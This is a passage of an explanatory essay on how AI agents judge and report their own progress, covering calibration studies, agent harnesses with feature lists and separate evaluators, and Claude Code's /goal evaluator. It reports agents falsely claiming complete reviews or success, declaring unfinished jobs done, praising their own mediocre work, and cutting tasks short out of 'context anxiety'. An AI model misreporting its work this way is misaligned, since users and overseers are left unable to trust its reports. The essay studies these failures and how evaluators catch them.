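Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to what each judgment requires. Forecasting the outcome gets easier as fewer actions remain that could change it. Judging current progress is easiest at the start, when the agent has usually met none of the requirements. Later, the agent has to check which ones it has met and whether they still hold. Likewise, after 30 searches for the 20 chairs, the checklist loop has 17 entries to verify, and one of them may name a chair who stepped down in the spring.

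Agents' mistakes about their current progress also carried over into their forecasts. When an agent wrongly reported progress and revised its forecast at the same time, the share of the task it expected to complete rose by 30.6 points on average, and the forecast's accuracy fell by 27.3 points.

Agents remained overconfident even after their last action, and the calibration error of their final reviews ranged from 0.09 to 0.35. Their confidence still distinguished correct from incorrect reports better than chance for every model and every type of report, though only barely for Gemini 3.8 Flash's reports on single steps. Rescaling the confidence also made it much better calibrated. For example, it cut the calibration error of GPT-6 Luna's forecasts during the work from 0.35 to 0.06.

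### Why the three studies disagree

| Study | Who makes the estimate | What decides success | Change during the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | Another copy of the model, reading the run | Tests that the agent can't see | Confidence falls whether or not the run succeeds |
| Barkan and colleagues | The working agent | Tests that the agent can't see | Confidence rises in Claude Sonnet models, while most OpenAI models discriminate better |
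| Yang and colleagues | The working agent | Listed conditions in a simulated room | Forecasts come down toward the actual result |

The clearest difference is in what the agent can check. An agent in a simulated room can see that nobody has eaten the bread. A coding agent can run its own tests but not the ones that decide the result, so it may learn little from its last few steps about whether it has succeeded. The household tasks also allowed at most 15 rounds and showed the agent how many were left, so by the last round it needed to do little more than describe the room to predict the outcome.

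The estimate also depends on who makes it and what the prompt asks. The copies that Kaddour and colleagues used read another agent's unfinished run, and the prompt told them to consider signs of confusion. Even runs that eventually succeed contain many such signs before they finish. The agents that Barkan and colleagues tested estimated their own chances. This difference may explain why Claude models became less confident in one study and more confident in the other, but the explanation is uncertain because the tasks and the versions of Claude also differed.

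*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) gives a more general reason to be cautious about an agent's confidence. Confidence can be higher in a successful run than in a failed one because the task was easy, because the run was nearly over, or because the attempt was going well, and only the last of these reflects progress. In three simulated text environments, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output distinguished successes from failures with scores of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80.

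This affects how to read the other studies. Barkan and colleagues compared estimates made after the same number of tool calls, which mostly removes the effect of being near the end but not the effect of easy tasks. Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates best separated successes from failures when made before the work began, when there was no progress to assess. A research system might likewise predict that it will find most of a government's ministers but few of the chairs of obscure bodies. That forecast would be useful, but it would show knowledge of the task rather than of the search's progress.

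Hathidara also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make better forecasts. At each step the agent stated a confidence c between 0 and 1, and the training rewarded it according to the final outcome Y, which was 1 for success and 0 for failure:

r = 1 − (c − Y)²

The average reward is highest when the agent's reported confidence c equals its true chance of success p, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating. In one live environment, versions of this training cut the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the agent's success rate. From its first step, the trained agent could recognise many of the tasks it would fail. It was much less able to tell good attempts at the same task from bad ones, which an agent needs to do if it is to abandon one approach and try another.

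### What agents say when they finish

Agents' final reports, which users see more often than forecasts, can be misleading. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files that were small enough to fit in their context windows. As with the request for 20 chairs, the agent could check every item against a list. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it, but agents still missed at least one file in 67.9 per cent of runs. In 80.4 per cent of those incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have covered everything or didn't mention the gap.

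Claude Opus 5 covered every file in 39 of its 100 runs, admitted that its review was incomplete in 25, and falsely claimed a complete review in 36. GPT-5.6 Sol covered every file in 41 runs and admitted that its review was incomplete in only 3. All of these agents had a record of the files they had opened, because their tool calls were in the transcript. The results don't show whether they failed to compare that record with the list or made the comparison and left it out of the report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

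False claims of success are less common in some settings. *CodeActionBench* (2026) had models write code to control a robot and end each attempt by stating whether it had succeeded. GPT-6 Astra claimed success on 3 of its 20 failed attempts, and Claude Opus 5 on 13 of its 38.

### A feature list for agents that declared the job done

Anthropic's engineers met this problem in long coding projects. A large program takes more work than fits in one context window, so they ran a series of sessions, each starting with no memory of the last. According to Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, the agent often tried to build everything at once in early sessions and ran out of context halfway through a feature. In later sessions, it would see the progress already made and "declare the job done".

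In those later sessions, the agent assessed progress in a sense. It saw a good deal of working code but didn't compare it with what the user had asked for. Anthropic therefore had a first agent turn the request into a list of features, each with steps for testing it. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had more than 200 entries, all of which the agent initially marked as failing. This first agent also created a progress file for recording the work done in each session.

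Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two members of Anthropic's Applied AI team, describe what each later session did:

1. Read the progress file.
2. Start the program and check that it works.
3. Choose one feature that still fails.
4. Build it and try it out in a browser.
5. If it works, save the code and mark the feature as passing.

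The harness kept starting new sessions until no feature was failing. This is the checklist loop on a much larger scale, and it has a similar weakness. The agent that built a feature also decided whether it passed, so it could remove an unfinished feature from the list by judging too leniently. The list could also be wrong, and Wilson says later sessions then had to carry out its mistakes.

### Wrapping up early near the context limit

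Another cause of early stopping had little to do with the goal. When the software company Cognition rebuilt its coding agent Devin around Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found that the model tracked its own context window. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that it was running out of space, even though it often had plenty left. Its estimates were very precise but consistently too low. Cognition calls this behavior "context anxiety".

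The mistake was a bad forecast of the model's resources, not of its success. Cognition added reminders at the beginning and end of the prompt. It also found that switching on a million-token window but letting the model use only 200,000 tokens worked well, and the model then behaved as if it had plenty of room. Anthropic's harness dealt with the same behaviour by clearing the context completely and giving a new session a written handover.

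### Planner, generator and evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness in which the agent that builds something no longer evaluates it. When Anthropic's engineers had asked agents to evaluate their own work, the agents praised it confidently, even when a person could see it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test gives a definite answer.

The new harness had three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator built the program in stages, called sprints, and an evaluator tested the running program by clicking through it in a browser, as a customer would. Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator could object until they agreed on what would count as done. They agreed on 27 criteria for the level editor in a program for making video games.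 The evaluator graded each sprint on the program's depth, function, appearance and code, and the generator had to keep working if any grade was low.

Anthropic tried building the game maker with and without this harness. A single agent produced something that looked finished, but when the engineer started a game, the characters didn't respond to the keyboard. The three agents produced a game that worked, although one wall was too high to jump over.

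The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator. The full harness also had a planner, which specified many more features, and it cost over 20 times as much. Nobody gave the single agent the same budget, and each version ran only once. The evaluator's logs are better evidence, because they record specific faults that the generator had missed and fixed only after the evaluator found them.

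The evaluator was also too lenient at first. It would find a real fault, decide that it wasn't serious and approve the work anyway. An engineer read its logs to find judgments they disagreed with, then rewrote the prompt, and repeated this several times before the grades seemed reasonable. Even then, the evaluator missed faults in parts of the program it hadn't explored thoroughly. Anthropic still found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

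That fits the results from Kaddour and colleagues, whose reviewers were separate copies of the same model but were still badly overconfident until the prompt told them to look for faults. A different model isn't necessarily stricter. In a small test with 25 tasks, both GPT and Gemini rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's.

An evaluator's accuracy also depends on what it can observe. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that language models often fail to catch false claims of success because they take a confident final message as evidence that the work is done. An evaluator that tries the program itself is harder to mislead in this way, but it still can't check everything. When the harness built a program for making music, the evaluator, Claude, could operate all the controls but couldn't hear the music, which was poor.

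### An evaluator built into the product

By May 2026, Anthropic had added a simpler evaluator to Claude Code. A user types /goal and a condition, such as "all the tests in this folder pass". Each time Claude finishes a turn, a smaller model reads the conversation and classifies the condition as met, not yet met or impossible. If the verdict is "not yet met", Claude keeps working, with the evaluator's reason as guidance.

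The other two verdicts are the conditions for dropping a persistent goal in Cohen and Levesque's definition. For the 20 chairs, the evaluator could end the run by judging that nobody has published the last three names. But it can't search for itself, because it sees only what is already in the conversation. If Claude searched once for each body and then wrote that it had tried everything, the evaluator might notice how few searches the transcript contained, or it might accept the statement.

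VentureBeat points out that the similar command in Codex instead has the working model judge its own success unless the user adds a separate evaluator. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* explains that when the criteria are stated, Claude doesn't have to decide what is "good enough". It still has to decide when the user doesn't set a goal.

### Parts that newer models made unnecessary

When Anthropic moved its harness from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the model stopped wrapping up early. The engineers could then remove the context resets, which Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls "dead weight" by that point. (In their talk, Prabaker and Wilson place this change one model later, between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but both of Anthropic's written accounts agree on the earlier date.)

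With Opus 4.6, the engineers also removed the sprints, because the model could build coherently for over two hours. They kept the planner, since the generator attempted too little without it. They also kept the evaluator, but had it review the program at the end of the build instead of after every sprint. It still found important gaps in the music program, where users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and the record button didn't record anything.

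Anthropic concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is too hard for the current model to do reliably alone. For easier tasks, it only adds expense. A new model could therefore change which tasks need an evaluator.

### Should a definition depend on a part that moves?

If a definition required a separate component for assessing progress, such as a feature list or an evaluator, Anthropic's harnesses would have qualified in both November and March. But if a later model did the same checking well in its own reasoning, the engineers would have good reason to remove the component, and the product would no longer count as an agent even though it had become better at the job. A definition that required the *model* to do the checking would instead exclude products that use a separate component, a problem raised earlier by the question of whether the agent is the model or the whole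 system.

Applying the requirement to the whole system avoids both problems, because the system's classification then doesn't depend on which part makes the comparison with the goal.

The main objection is that nobody can reliably confirm such a requirement from the design. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 ran in the same harness but stopped for different reasons, so a tester would have to repeat the tests for each new version. This extra work comes from how quickly the products change, which is why the AI Agent Index already dates its descriptions. Testers could also remove one component at a time to see what gets worse, as Anthropic's engineers did with their harness and Choubey and colleagues did with their written criteria.

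Accuracy would be a much worse criterion for agency, because whether a model met it could depend on one instruction in the prompt. If an agent had to predict its success rate to within 25 percentage points, none of the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested would have qualified with an ordinary review after the work. When the prompt asked the models to look for bugs in the same patches, Claude would have qualified and GPT would have narrowly missed.
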